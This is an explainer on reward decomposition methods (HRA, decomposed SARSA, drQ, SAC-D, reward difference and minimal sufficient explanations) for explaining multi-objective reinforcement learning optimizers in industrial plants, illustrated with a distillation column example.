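# Reward decomposition explanations for multi-objective plant optimization

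## What does a learned plant optimizer weigh, and why does its score not explain its moves?

Reward decomposition is a method for explaining the choices of a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. An industrial plant usually has to keep energy costs low, product quality and output high, and equipment within its limits. Standard training methods maximize a single number, so engineers add these aims into one score. The total does not show which aim led to a given move. Reward decomposition predicts the future score separately for each aim and compares those predictions between the move the controller made and another it could have made.

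### What the optimizer does, and how far it has come

A process plant is automated in layers. In the lowest layer, feedback loops hold temperatures, flows, pressures and levels at target values called setpoints. A higher layer chooses the setpoints, mostly on economic grounds, and a learned optimizer fits most naturally there. Every few minutes it reads the plant's measurements and issues new setpoints for the loops to follow. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) favour this arrangement for plants that engineers understand well, with proven controllers keeping the plant stable and the learned one improving its economics. They consider reinforcement learning unnecessary if the process settles much faster than prices or demand change, because the plant can simply solve a fresh optimization at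 each change. It is worth using when the process responds about as slowly as prices or demand change, so that a choice made now affects what will be possible some hours later.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes one such controller on the real heating network of a research factory. The network has a boiler, a storage tank and two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity. Every 180 seconds the controller picks one of three settings for each of the four devices. Local controllers still run the pumps and valves, and the automation system returns to the older rule-based strategy whenever the temperature in a separate buffer tank leaves its permitted range.

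Few controllers of this kind run in real plants. Bloor and colleagues found many successes in simulation but a "persistent gap" between those studies and industrial use, which they tentatively attribute to the amount of experience that many of the algorithms need. Another obstacle is that gains in simulation may not carry over to the real plant, as the heating network shows. Over 90 simulated days, the learned controller beat the rule-based one on operating cost, at 7.2 against 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and kept the supply slightly closer to its target temperature. In three days on the real network, it did worse on both measures, with a cost of 8.6 against 8.3 cents and a temperature shortfall of 3.5 against 1.1 kelvin.

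The best-known success is a distillation column at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials in Japan, where operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the supplier Yokogawa, a learned controller ran the valves for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover. It has since been in routine service for more than four years. Over the year after the trial, steam use was about 40 percent lower than under manual control. These are the companies' own figures, but four years of service suggests that the controller is more than a demonstration.

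### How several aims become one number

In reinforcement learning, the *state* is the set of measurements and other inputs that the optimizer reads at one moment, such as temperatures, flows and the price of electricity. A *move* is what the optimizer does in response (textbooks call it an action). After each move the optimizer receives a *reward*, a single number, and training adjusts the optimizer to make the total reward over time as large as possible. Engineers commonly calculate a plant's reward by multiplying a *component* for each objective by a *weight* and adding the results. The *policy* is the rule, learned in training, that maps a state to a move.

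The weights contain a good deal of human judgement. In the heating network, electricity, gas and maintenance are already measured in money, but the engineers had to decide how many cents to assign to a lukewarm supply or a gas unit that starts too often. They used the behaviour of the old rule-based controller as their reference. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, faced the same choice for industrial air compressors. Their reward is the negative sum of three terms: the cost of electricity, a penalty for pressure above a reference value, and a penalty for switching compressors on and off too often. They chose the penalty sizes after preliminary trials. Once training starts, such weights are part of a single summed reward, and nobody can see them by watching the controller work.

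A move also has consequences long after the step in which it happens. Filling a heat store uses gas now and may save money in the evening. The optimizer therefore has to rank moves by all their consequences, and for this it needs a *discount factor*, a number below 1, written γ, that makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives *k* steps from now is multiplied by γ^k. With a decision every five minutes and a discount factor of 0.99, a reward one day ahead counts at about 5.5 percent of its full value. Because the factor applies per step, its effect depends on the length of the step. With a factor of 0.9 and 20-second steps, a reward five minutes ahead counts at about a fifth of its full value.

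The *Q-value* puts these pieces together. It is the expected discounted sum of future rewards after a given move in a given state, with the policy making every later move:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k+1}\;\middle|\;s_t=s,\;a_t=a,\;\pi\right]$$

Here *s* is the state, *a* the move, *r* the reward and π the policy. *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024), an open-source collection of simulated chemical processes for testing such controllers, uses the same definition with a finite end point. Because the definition is conditioned on π, the number is a forecast for a plant that this policy keeps controlling. If an operator takes over after the first move, the forecast no longer applies.

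A plant with dozens of sensors has too many states to list a Q-value for each, so a neural network called the *critic* estimates Q-values from experience. In many designs, a second network represents the policy, and training shifts it toward moves with high estimated Q-values. An ordinary critic has one output, the estimated total reward.

### A column with three moves

An invented example of the difficulty is a distillation column that separates two liquids by their boiling points. Steam heats a reboiler at the bottom, vapour rises through the column, and liquid runs down against it. More steam gives a sharper separation, but too much causes flooding, in which the rising vapour holds the liquid back, the column fills up, and the separation collapses.

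A learned optimizer runs the column. Its reward is the sum of four components: energy cost, product quality, throughput, and a penalty for nearing the flooding limit. In the current state, the optimizer can make one of three moves, and the critic gives each move a total Q-value in points.

| Move | What it does | Total Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Raise the reboiler steam | 39 |
| B | Hold everything as it is | 34 |
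| C | Cut the feed to the column | 37 |

The optimizer raises the steam, which is the top-ranked move in the table. Cutting the feed ranks second, 2 points behind, and holding ranks last. The table does not show why the moves rank in this order.

The absolute size of a Q-value doesn't help either. Only the differences between moves are informative, so a score of 39 is neither high nor low by itself. If the engineers had added one point to the reward at every step, whatever the controller did, then with a discount factor of 0.99 every Q-value would rise by 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 points, and the ranking of moves would stay the same.

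A's 2-point lead over C could arise in many ways. The two might be level on energy, throughput and flooding, with A 2 points better on quality. Or A might gain 12 points on quality and throughput together and lose 10 on steam and flooding risk. A sensible operator would treat these cases differently, because the second is a large trade in which gains and losses nearly cancel. If those losses should be weighted a quarter more heavily, they come to 12.5 points and C becomes the better move. A critic that has learned only the total gives the same scores in both cases.

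The optimizer chose move A for its expected consequences, so an explanation has to include them. Any engineer can log the four components of the reward as they come in, but the log covers only what has already happened. The extra steam from A registers on the energy meter at once, while purity at the top of the column responds later, so for a while the log would show the extra energy use but not the gain in purity.

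### What an operator has to decide

An operator who sees the steam go up has to accept the controller's move or take over. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the Yokkaichi staff recalls several phone calls during the 35-day trial from operators who asked whether they could stop the AI. The AI was adjusting the valves in ways they had not thought of. The moves turned out well, and the operators grew used to them. But they could not have used a score to judge the moves at the time of the call, because the controller would have rated its own move highly whether or not it was a good one.

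The plant dealt with the problem by introducing the controller slowly. For six months, according to Control Global, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed the accepted ones into the control system themselves. Before that, engineers had sent the model back for more training whenever its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear. Rule-based limits, alarms and interlocks stayed in force throughout, and operators could always switch the AI off. This works, but the trust it builds applies only to one model on one column, and much of it has to be rebuilt after retraining.

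To judge a move, an operator needs to know which objective prompted it. If the optimizer raised the steam for purity, the operator can check the analyser to see whether purity is slipping. If it raised the steam for throughput while the downstream tank is full, the move is pointless however high it ranks. The operator also needs to know what the plant gives up. More steam costs money and reduces the margin to flooding, and an operator who would accept the expense at any time may not accept the smaller margin when the feed is unsteady.

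The hardest thing to judge is whether the controller's reward weights still match the plant's priorities. The price of steam may have doubled since the weights were fixed before training, or a customer may have relaxed a specification, but the controller still optimizes for the old balance. That balance may also have been wrong from the start. On the heating network, the learned controller kept the storage tank permanently active, switched it often between charging and discharging, and never used the second heat and power unit. This kept the network stable but did not take advantage of swings in the electricity price. Lademann and colleagues attribute the behaviour to three entangled causes: the controller had no forecasts among its inputs, the weights and the delay of the rewards may have given too little support to long-term savings, and the discount factor shrank future rewards too much.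 Each cause needs a different fix. In the real trial, the summed reward was far lower than that of the old rules, but it could not separate the causes, so the engineers had to infer them from the pattern of operation.

### Reasons in measurements and reasons in objectives

A policy's move can be explained by the input measurements that led to it. For example, the policy increased the steam because a temperature in the column had fallen. The same move can also be explained by which objectives it was expected to improve and which it was expected to make worse, in this case protecting purity but using more energy.

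The same controller can be explained through its measurements and through its expected outcomes. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on a standard laboratory problem in which two pumps feed four connected water tanks and the levels in the lower two have to follow their setpoints. Their analysis of the measurements showed that the level error in the second tank had the most influence on the first pump, and the error in the first tank had the most influence on the second pump. Their analysis of expected outcomes showed that the controller had first prioritized bringing the second tank to its setpoint and only later reduced both errors together. An engineer could use the first analysis to check that the controller responds to sensible signals, but only the second shows an order of priorities.

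Research on industrial controllers has tended to explain decisions by their inputs. Bezold and colleagues explained their compressor controller by varying its inputs directly and by using SHAP, a technique from game theory that divides a model's output among its inputs. They found that system pressure and the demand forecast dominate its decisions. This helps check whether the controller's behavior is physically plausible, but it doesn't show whether a given switch of compressors was meant to reduce the electricity bill or the pressure penalty. The survey *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) judges that data scientists can read such attributions but factory-floor operators can rarely act on them.

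Operators already use measurements to diagnose problems. For *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues observed and interviewed ten control-room operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants. When a key variable drifted, the operators plotted related variables up to eight hours back. If that was not enough, they searched weeks or months of history for a similar situation and looked at what had worked then. Five operators later tried a prototype that explained forecasts of pulp quality. They preferred a combination of input importance and counterfactual examples, meaning past cases in which the outcome had been different. This was a small group, and the prototype made forecasts but did not choose moves. Still, these operators already compared the present case with others, and an explanation that compares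 move A with move C relies on much the same habit.

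## How is a value function split into separate objectives?

Comparing move A with move C on each objective requires a critic with one output per reward component instead of a single output for the total. This works because when the total reward is the sum of its components, the total Q-value is the sum of the components' Q-values.

### Why the parts add up

Suppose the reward at each step is a weighted sum of *m* components, $r=\sum_i w_i r^{(i)}$. Substituting this sum into the definition of the Q-value gives

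$$
\begin{aligned}
Q^{\pi}(s,a)&=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,r^{(i)}_{t+k+1}\right]\\
&=\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r^{(i)}_{t+k+1}\right]=\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,Q^{\pi}_i(s,a)
\end{aligned}
$$

Each expectation is conditioned on *s*, *a* and π as before. The second line follows because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The *component Q-value* $Q^{\pi}_i$ is the Q-value computed from a single reward component.

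MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) give this proof in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* and point out that it restricts only how the components combine. Each component can be any function of the plant's measurements, including a nonlinear one such as the square of a purity error, or a penalty that stays at zero until the pressure passes a reference value, as in the air-compressor reward described earlier. The components don't have to be independent. More steam may change energy use, purity and flooding risk together, and the components' values still add up to the total value.

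The proof requires every component to refer to the same policy. The energy component of a Q-value is therefore the expected energy cost while the controller pursues all its objectives together. This is usually higher than the lowest cost the plant could reach if it optimized only energy. Every component must also use the same discount factor, because otherwise γ^k could not be factored out of the sum.

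To learn the components, the training program must receive the reward as a list of terms. This often takes little work, because the reward code already computes the terms before adding them. Kim and colleagues automated this step for their simulated water tanks. A language model reads the code of the reward function, identifies the terms that have a physical meaning, and rewrites the function to return them one by one.

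### From faster learning to explanation

Value functions were split by objective before the method was used for explanation. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built a complex controller from simpler subagents. Each subagent learned Q-values for its own reward, and a central arbitrator chose the action with the highest total Q-value. Russell and Zimdars found that the subagents together reach the best overall policy if they learn with SARSA, which uses the actions the whole controller takes. They do not reach it with ordinary Q-learning, because each subagent's values then assume that its own preferred action comes next.

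Fourteen years later, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward to learn faster. Their neural network, HRA, has one output, or *head*, for each reward component. A single component often depends on only a few features of the state, so its values are easier to learn than those of the total reward. In one test, a program had to collect five fruits on a 10-by-10 grid, with a head for each of ten possible fruit locations. HRA clearly outperformed a standard method that used the same network. It also scored above human level in the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*.

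HRA's heads learn by the kind of Q-learning that Russell and Zimdars had found inadequate. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledged that choosing moves by the sum of such heads generally does not give the best policy, but they accepted this because they wanted a good policy quickly. Their best results on the fruit task came from a variant in which every head predicts the rewards of the same fixed policy, random movement. The additivity proof applies to this variant, so its heads add up exactly to the total value of that policy. However, because the predictions assume random moves, they are of little use to an operator who wants to know what the actual controller will do next.

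In 2018, Erwig, Fern and colleagues turned reward decomposition toward explanation in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. They had programmers label each reward with a type, and tested this on another fruit-collecting grid, this time with random lightning strikes that ended the run. The grid had nine reward types, one for each fruit location and one for lightning. They noticed that treating each reward type as a subagent gives the same learning problem Russell and Zimdars had studied, so they adopted the SARSA-style solution. They also introduced the reward difference explanation (RDX), which lists the differences between two moves component by component.

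A year later, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues asked which learning rule produces component values suitable for explanations. They compared HRA and decomposed SARSA with a rule they adapted from earlier work on cooperating agents and called decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ).

### Three choices of the next move

All three rules learn from the same kind of record: the plant was in state *s*, the controller made move *a*, each component *c* paid a reward $r_c$, and the plant went to state *s′*. The program then shifts its stored value $Q_c(s,a)$ a small step toward a target:

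$$r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a')$$

The target is the reward just received plus a discounted estimate of later rewards. Computing that estimate requires a next action *a′*, and the rules differ only in how *a′* is chosen.

For each component, HRA uses the next move that is best for that component alone. Decomposed SARSA uses the move the controller actually made next. During training this move is sometimes random, because the controller has to try unfamiliar moves to learn about them. drQ adds up the components for each possible next move and uses the move with the highest sum for every component.

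A small example without discounting shows the effect. Suppose a move earns no reward and leads to a state with two options, either of which ends the run. Option *x* scores −8 on energy and +10 on throughput, and option *y* scores 0 on both. The table gives the value each rule assigns to that first move. For decomposed SARSA, the controller is assumed to pick between the options at random one time in ten, so it takes *x* 95 percent of the time.

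| Rule | Next move in the target | Energy | Throughput | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | Best for each component separately | 0 | +10 | 10 |
| Decomposed SARSA | The move actually made, exploration included | −7.6 | +9.5 | 1.9 |
| drQ | Best for the sum | −8 | +10 | 2 |

The controller will choose *x*, which has the higher sum, so the true values are −8 and +10, for a total of 2. HRA takes the energy figure from *y* and the throughput figure from *x*, though no single move achieves both. The error is always an overestimate, because the best values for each component can never add up to less than the best sum. It can also lead to bad decisions. If another move led to a certain gain of 5 points, HRA would still choose the one it rates at 10 and gain only 2.

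In a distillation column, HRA would calculate its energy component as if the controller were about to save steam, and its quality component as if the controller were about to use plenty. An operator reading these figures would see low energy use and high purity, although the plant cannot have both.

Decomposed SARSA keeps the components consistent with each other, but they describe the controller's behavior during training. An exploring controller sometimes opens the steam valve too far, so near the flooding limit its flooding component includes accidents that the finished controller would avoid. Reducing exploration does not solve the problem because, as Juozapaitis and colleagues point out, an explanation also needs accurate values for rejected moves, and the controller learns those only by trying them.

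drQ avoids both faults, and Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that it converges. Their theorem concerns a program that keeps a table with a separate entry for every combination of state, move and component. The program must update every state and move again and again without end. Its step sizes $\alpha_t$ must also shrink at a suitable rate, so that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite. Then, with probability one, every component value converges to the true component Q-value of the policy that is best for the summed reward.

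The usual convergence proof for Q-learning doesn't cover the individual components. It requires every update to bring the estimates closer to the correct values, which isn't guaranteed for a single component early in training because the action with the highest total value keeps changing. Juozapaitis and colleagues showed that the requirement is met after a finite number of updates. Even then, if an action that saves resources and one that raises output have almost equal totals, a small error in the estimates can change which of them enters the target. The component values then shift a great deal while the total hardly changes.

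No real plant meets the theorem's conditions, because its measurements vary continuously and it never visits every state even once. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore gave a version for neural networks. The networks learn from stored experience, and a periodically updated copy of them picks the next move with the highest summed value. The theorem does not extend to this version. Other researchers have used the same rule. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023), for example, a robot picks a point in a camera image by adding up the value maps of several separate networks.

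### A test against exact values

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the three rules in Cliffworld, a grid small enough to calculate every component value exactly. A program moves one cell at a time in four directions. It loses 10 points for falling off a cliff and gains 10 for a gold bar, 1 for one treasure and 15 for another. It must also avoid a monster. A run ends when the program falls off a cliff, meets the monster or reaches a treasure. The reward has four components: cliff, gold, monster and treasure. The best route leads around and along a line of cliffs to the larger treasure.

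They trained the neural-network form of each rule with a discount factor of 0.99. The share of random moves fell from 90 to 10 percent and stayed there. As training went on, they used the known layout of the grid to calculate the true component values of each rule's current policy, then measured the average gap between these and the learned values. For drQ and decomposed SARSA, the gap shrank to nearly zero, and both found the best route. HRA's gap stayed large, and it never learned the route.

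HRA's mistake is clearest in the cell directly below a treasure. The correct move is up, but HRA moves right, hits the wall, and stays in the cell until time runs out. Its treasure component is about the same for every move, since delaying the treasure by one step reduces its value by only 1 percent. Its gold component is higher for the three moves that don't end the run, because the program could still fetch the gold after any of them. The sum is therefore higher for waiting than for taking the treasure. The same is true at every later step, so HRA ends up with neither the gold nor the treasure. A plant controller with this fault could keep putting off a costly but necessary move, while its component values still included benefits it never pursued.

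The exploration error of decomposed SARSA was too small to matter here, though Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that it can produce counterintuitive explanations. Cliffworld is also an easy test for learned values because each component had a linear network with one input per cell. This amounts to a table, so the experiment stayed close to the setting of the theorem. On a simulated moon landing with more ordinary networks, drQ and decomposed SARSA again learned good policies and HRA did not, but that task has no exact component values for comparison.

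### Continuous moves

HRA and drQ search a list of moves for the best one. A plant controller often has no such list, because it can set a valve or a setpoint anywhere within a range. Many controllers for continuous moves therefore use an *actor-critic* method, which pairs the critic with a separate policy network. MacGlashan and colleagues showed how to split the critic in a broad class of these methods:

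1. Give the critic one output for each reward component.
2. Train each output with the original method's update, using that component's reward in place of the total.
3. Add up the weighted outputs whenever the method improves the policy.

The next action used for every component comes from a single policy network, so all the components refer to the same policy.

Their main example is SAC-D, a decomposed version of *soft actor-critic* (SAC), a standard method for continuous control. SAC pays the controller a bonus for keeping its moves somewhat random, so that it doesn't settle on one habit too early. The technical name for this randomness is *entropy*. The critic's total includes the bonus, and the plant's own components would not add up to it. SAC-D therefore treats the entropy bonus as one more component, with the reward

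$$r_{m+1}=-\gamma\,\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')$$

where α sets the size of the bonus. (MacGlashan and colleagues print this term without the minus sign in their algorithm, but their own formula for SAC requires it.) Operators have no use for an entropy component, yet without it the components on their screen would not sum to the value that the controller maximizes. SAC-D's component values also describe a slightly noisier controller than the one that MacGlashan and colleagues tested. In training, the policy draws its moves at random from a distribution, and in the tests it always made the move at the centre of that distribution. This is a milder form of the problem with decomposed SARSA.

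SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because training the policy to maximize a single critic's estimate would favor actions whose value that critic overestimates by chance. With several components, the lower estimate can be chosen for each component or for the total. Suppose one critic predicts −8 for energy and +10 for throughput, a total of 2, and the other predicts −6 and +7, a total of 1. Taking the lower figure for each component gives −8 and +7, a total of −1, which is below both critics' totals. SAC-D compares the totals and takes every component from the critic with the lower total, which gives −6 and +7 here. MacGlashan and colleagues found that comparing totals reduces underestimation and improves performance.

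The remaining difficulty is that all the outputs share most of one network. Training on each component's error changes the shared part, and these changes can conflict, or one can be large enough to swamp the rest. MacGlashan and colleagues added a correction called *conflict-averse gradient descent* (CAGrad), which reweights the changes at each step to maximize the smallest improvement among the components. Components with unusually large errors tend to get less weight.

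They compared the variants with ordinary SAC on eight simulated tasks: a moon lander, a two-legged walker on easy and on hard ground, and five other jointed bodies that have to run or hop. The rewards had between two and nine components, and all methods used SAC settings published by other researchers. A naive version, which has the entropy component but neither of the other two changes, did significantly worse than SAC over the eight tasks. With both changes, the decomposed controller did slightly better than SAC on average, though its scores varied more. It did much better than SAC on the task with the walker on hard ground.

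The correction slows training. On the hard-ground walker, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D without the correction ran 142, and SAC-D with it ran 26, nearly seven times slower than SAC. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that a different solver could reduce the slowdown. The policy network does not change, so the finished controller runs as fast as before.

SAC-D does not always need the correction, but it failed badly without it on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot. Even an untrained robot seldom falls into a state that stops the run, so most runs last until time is up and the stored experience contains few early endings. When one does appear, every component's future rewards drop to zero at once, which causes very large prediction errors. In ordinary SAC these errors may partly cancel, because the robot loses future progress but also saves future effort, whereas in SAC-D each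 component is trained on its full error. When MacGlashan and colleagues trained on a version of Ant that never ends early, most of the difference from SAC disappeared, which supports this explanation.

Process plants have rare trips and emergency shutdowns. If training treats a trip as the end of a run, the components for energy and throughput will both have sudden large errors like those that disrupted training on Ant. The correction, or a careful definition of when a run ends, therefore matters more for a plant than the average benchmark score suggests.

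The benchmark scores measure policy performance, so they are good evidence that splitting the critic need not make a controller worse. But a policy can score well even when its component values are wrong, because the errors can cancel in the sum. Cliffworld tests the split more directly because its exact values are known.

### Component critics in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on component critics has returned to HRA's original aim of improving training. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, in a test on image generators, separate heads for three rewards outperformed a single shared head on all three. The designs differ in ways that matter for explanation, and their names can be misleading.

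Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation*, trained real robot arms with a critic that has one head for the task and one for grasping. They call it a Hybrid Reward Architecture, but both heads use the next action chosen by the controller's actual policies, so it is closer to SAC-D than to HRA. After 160 minutes of training, the controller moved a banana to its target in 90 percent of test runs, compared with 60 percent for the best earlier method. It reset a metal pot in 55 percent of runs, while the earlier method always failed. These gains can't be credited to the split alone, because the new method also added a reward for grasping and trained the gripper differently.

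Two choices by Li and colleagues make the heads less suitable as explanations. They add the gripper's entropy bonus to the task head, which therefore mixes task progress with a reward for randomness. They also take the lower estimate separately for each head, which MacGlashan and colleagues found causes underestimation. *VaDar* (2026) splits a SAC critic into task completion and safety. It averages ten critics instead of taking the lower estimate, so the component averages still add up to the average total. However, it caps the task head's targets, so that head is not always a true component Q-value.

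Many robotics groups use another method, *proximal policy optimization* (PPO). Its critic estimates the value of a state under the current policy, not of each move. The same proof shows that a state value splits into components. For example, *Energy-Efficient Risk-Constrained Adaptive Semantic Communications Under Uncertain Adversarial Threats* (2026) gives a radio controller separate heads for energy, transmission quality, delay and the risk of rare bad outcomes. Such heads could show a plant operator how much energy the controller is likely to use from now on, but comparing moves A and C directly requires a critic that evaluates moves.

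PPO improves its policy using *advantages*, which measure how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted for that state. If the training program computes an advantage for each reward component and adds them up, the policy is still trained to maximize the summed reward. *DriveZero* (2026), a system for self-driving cars, does this with eight value channels and uses the split only for training the critic and for diagnosis. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) rescales the advantages of three reward groups separately before adding them. This changes the balance between the groups, so the reward weights no longer show how much each group counts.

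*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) keeps the relative sizes of the advantages but intervenes later. It divides the reward terms into task terms, such as moving at the right speed, and regularizers, such as penalties for using too much torque. When a regularizer would push the policy against a task term, the method removes the conflicting part of the push. It scored 9.5 percent better on average than ordinary PPO over 13 standard tasks and two custom sets. Splitting the critic without this step improved the score by only 2.1 percent on the standard tasks and lowered it by 12 percent on the custom ones.

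In SAC-D, CAGrad changes how the critic learns, and the policy still maximizes the weighted sum. Munn and colleagues get most of their gain by changing the policy's own update, so that a regularizer counts for less than its weight whenever it conflicts with the task. This weakens the link between the reward and the policy. If engineers used this method on a plant and classed energy cost as a regularizer, the controller would save less energy than the weights imply. Its energy head could still forecast the bill correctly, but the weighted sum of the heads would no longer reflect the priorities that shaped the policy.

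## Which objective drove a particular move?

A critic with one output per reward component supplies the figures missing from the distillation column's total scores. Suppose its weighted outputs are as follows, where the constraint component is the penalty for nearing the flooding limit.

| Move | Energy | Quality | Throughput | Constraint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: raise the reboiler steam | −42 | −8 | +95 | −6 | 39 |
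| B: hold everything as it is | −36 | −20 | +93 | −3 | 34 |
| C: cut the feed | −33 | −9 | +81 | −2 | 37 |

Because these are Q-values, the −42 for energy covers all the column's later energy use, and not only the extra steam of this move.

One way to explain move A is to pick the largest number in its row. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* does this in its "shallow" explanations, which name the component with the highest value as the one that contributed most to a robot's choice. For A, that component is throughput, at +95. But throughput is also the highest value for B and C, because the column earns most of its points by making product, regardless of steam use. Throughput differs by only 2 points between A and B, so it can hardly be the reason for choosing A over B.

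A single component's value, like the total, has no natural zero. If the engineers had scored throughput as a shortfall from a target, its three values might be −25, −27 and −39, and energy would have the largest bar for A and B.

### Subtracting one move from another

The reward difference explanation (RDX) avoids this problem by subtracting the values of one move from those of another. For component *i* and moves *a* and *b*, the difference is

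$$\Delta_i(s,a,b)=w_i\left[Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)-Q_i^{\pi}(s,b)\right]$$

A positive difference is an advantage of *a* over *b*, and a negative one is a disadvantage. The differences add up to the gap between the two totals.

| Comparison | Energy | Quality | Throughput | Constraint | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −6 | +12 | +2 | −3 | +5 |
| A minus C | −9 | +1 | +14 | −4 | +2 |

Raising the steam scores higher than holding mainly because it protects quality. It gains 12 points on quality and loses 6 on energy and 3 on the margin to flooding. It scores higher than cutting the feed mainly because it keeps up throughput, and quality is almost level between the two. Its 2-point lead over C is the difference between 15 points of gains and 13 points of losses.

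Adding up the differences is also a quick check for mistakes. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition* includes a sample prompt that asks a language model to explain a robot's choice of object. The chosen object has a total of 1.073 and one alternative has 1.003, yet the prompt lists the differences as −0.02 for colour and −0.09 for shape. Both differences can't be negative if the chosen object has the higher total. The component values in the same prompt give +0.09 for shape.

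Juozapaitis and colleagues built an interface in which a user steps through a recorded run and picks any two moves to compare. They used it to find out why a controller let a simulated moon lander crash. The controller had been trained with HRA, the method whose heads each assume their own best next move. The RDX showed that the controller left the engines off because doing so scored better on fuel and on the ongoing penalties for high speed and instability, even though the lander would crash.

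### The shortest list of reasons that is enough

An operator can read four differences at a glance, but a plant's reward may have a dozen terms. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore defined the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which reduces the RDX to two short lists. MSX⁺ holds the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. MSX⁻ holds the fewest disadvantages that make every item in MSX⁺ necessary.

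To find MSX⁺, a program first adds up the sizes of all the disadvantages:

$$d=\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i<0}|\Delta_i|,\qquad \text{MSX}^{+}=\arg\min_{M}|M|\ \text{ such that }\ \sum_{i\in M}\Delta_i>d$$

It then takes the advantages in order of size, largest first, and stops as soon as their sum exceeds *d*. For MSX⁻, it removes the smallest advantage from MSX⁺ and calls the remaining sum *v*. It then looks for the fewest disadvantages that exceed *v*:

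$$v=\sum_{i\in \text{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_i-\min_{i\in \text{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_i,\qquad \text{MSX}^{-}=\arg\min_{M}|M|\ \text{ such that }\ \sum_{i\in M}|\Delta_i|>v$$

where *M* now contains only disadvantages. If several sets are equally small, the program prefers the one with the larger sum.

For A against B, the disadvantages total 6 + 3 = 9. Quality's 12 points exceed this, so MSX⁺ contains quality alone. Removing quality leaves *v* = 0. Any disadvantage exceeds this, so the program lists the largest one, energy. The explanation is that A beats B on quality, despite doing worse on energy. For A against C, the disadvantages total 13. Throughput's 14 points are enough to exceed this, and energy is again the critical disadvantage.

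Comparing the two rejected moves gives a longer list. C beats B by 3 points overall. It is ahead by 3 on energy, 11 on quality and 1 on the constraint, but behind by 12 on throughput. Quality alone doesn't outweigh the loss on throughput, so energy is also needed to justify ranking C above B. Together, quality and energy come to 14 points, so both are in MSX⁺.

If one move is better on every component, it has no disadvantages to outweigh, so Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both lists empty. If a move needs all its advantages to outweigh its disadvantages, the MSX shortens the explanation little, if at all.

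The short lists can leave out something an operator cares about. When a single advantage is enough, MSX⁻ is the largest disadvantage. In both comparisons for move A that is energy, so the explanation omits the smaller margin to flooding. An operator with an unsteady feed may care more about those 3 or 4 points than about the steam bill. A plant display should probably always show the constraint terms, even when the MSX omits them.

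A small error in the critic can also change the lists. A's throughput advantage over C is 14 points, and its disadvantages total 13. If the critic had overestimated the throughput advantage by 1.5 points, A would still win, but throughput alone would no longer outweigh the disadvantages, and quality would join it on the list. The list also depends on how finely the engineers divide the reward, since one large advantage split into three terms may take up three places.

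Minimal sufficient explanations are older than the RDX. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, used them to explain the recommendations of a program that advises students on courses. Each reason was an outcome, such as completing six courses by the final term, and its value was the reward for that outcome times its expected frequency. Their method assumed the worst possible reward for every reason left out, and added reasons, the most useful first, until the sum exceeded the total value of every other action.

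Their lists were short. Explaining a course recommendation required one or two of four possible reasons. Explaining the prompts from a second program, which helps people with dementia wash their hands, required two to six of 19. The lists tended to be longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best.

The newer MSX only has to show that the move beats one named alternative, and it uses the predicted disadvantages instead of the worst possible ones. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that this gives shorter explanations, and that Khan and colleagues did not show users the negative reasons. Khan and colleagues' older rule is more cautious. If it left out the column's flooding penalty, it would have to count that penalty at its worst possible level, so it would be more likely to include it.

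### Compared with what?

The main reason for move A is quality if the alternative is move B and throughput if the alternative is move C. Both answers are correct, so an explanation should always name the alternative, which someone has to choose.

The controller's second choice is an obvious move to compare against. Amitai, Septon and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, use it by default because they consider it the most likely alternative and often the most informative. On the column, that is C, and the comparison shows how close the decision was. The second choice works less well for continuous moves, because the second-best valve opening may be 41.9 percent when the best is 42, and the two then score almost the same on every objective.

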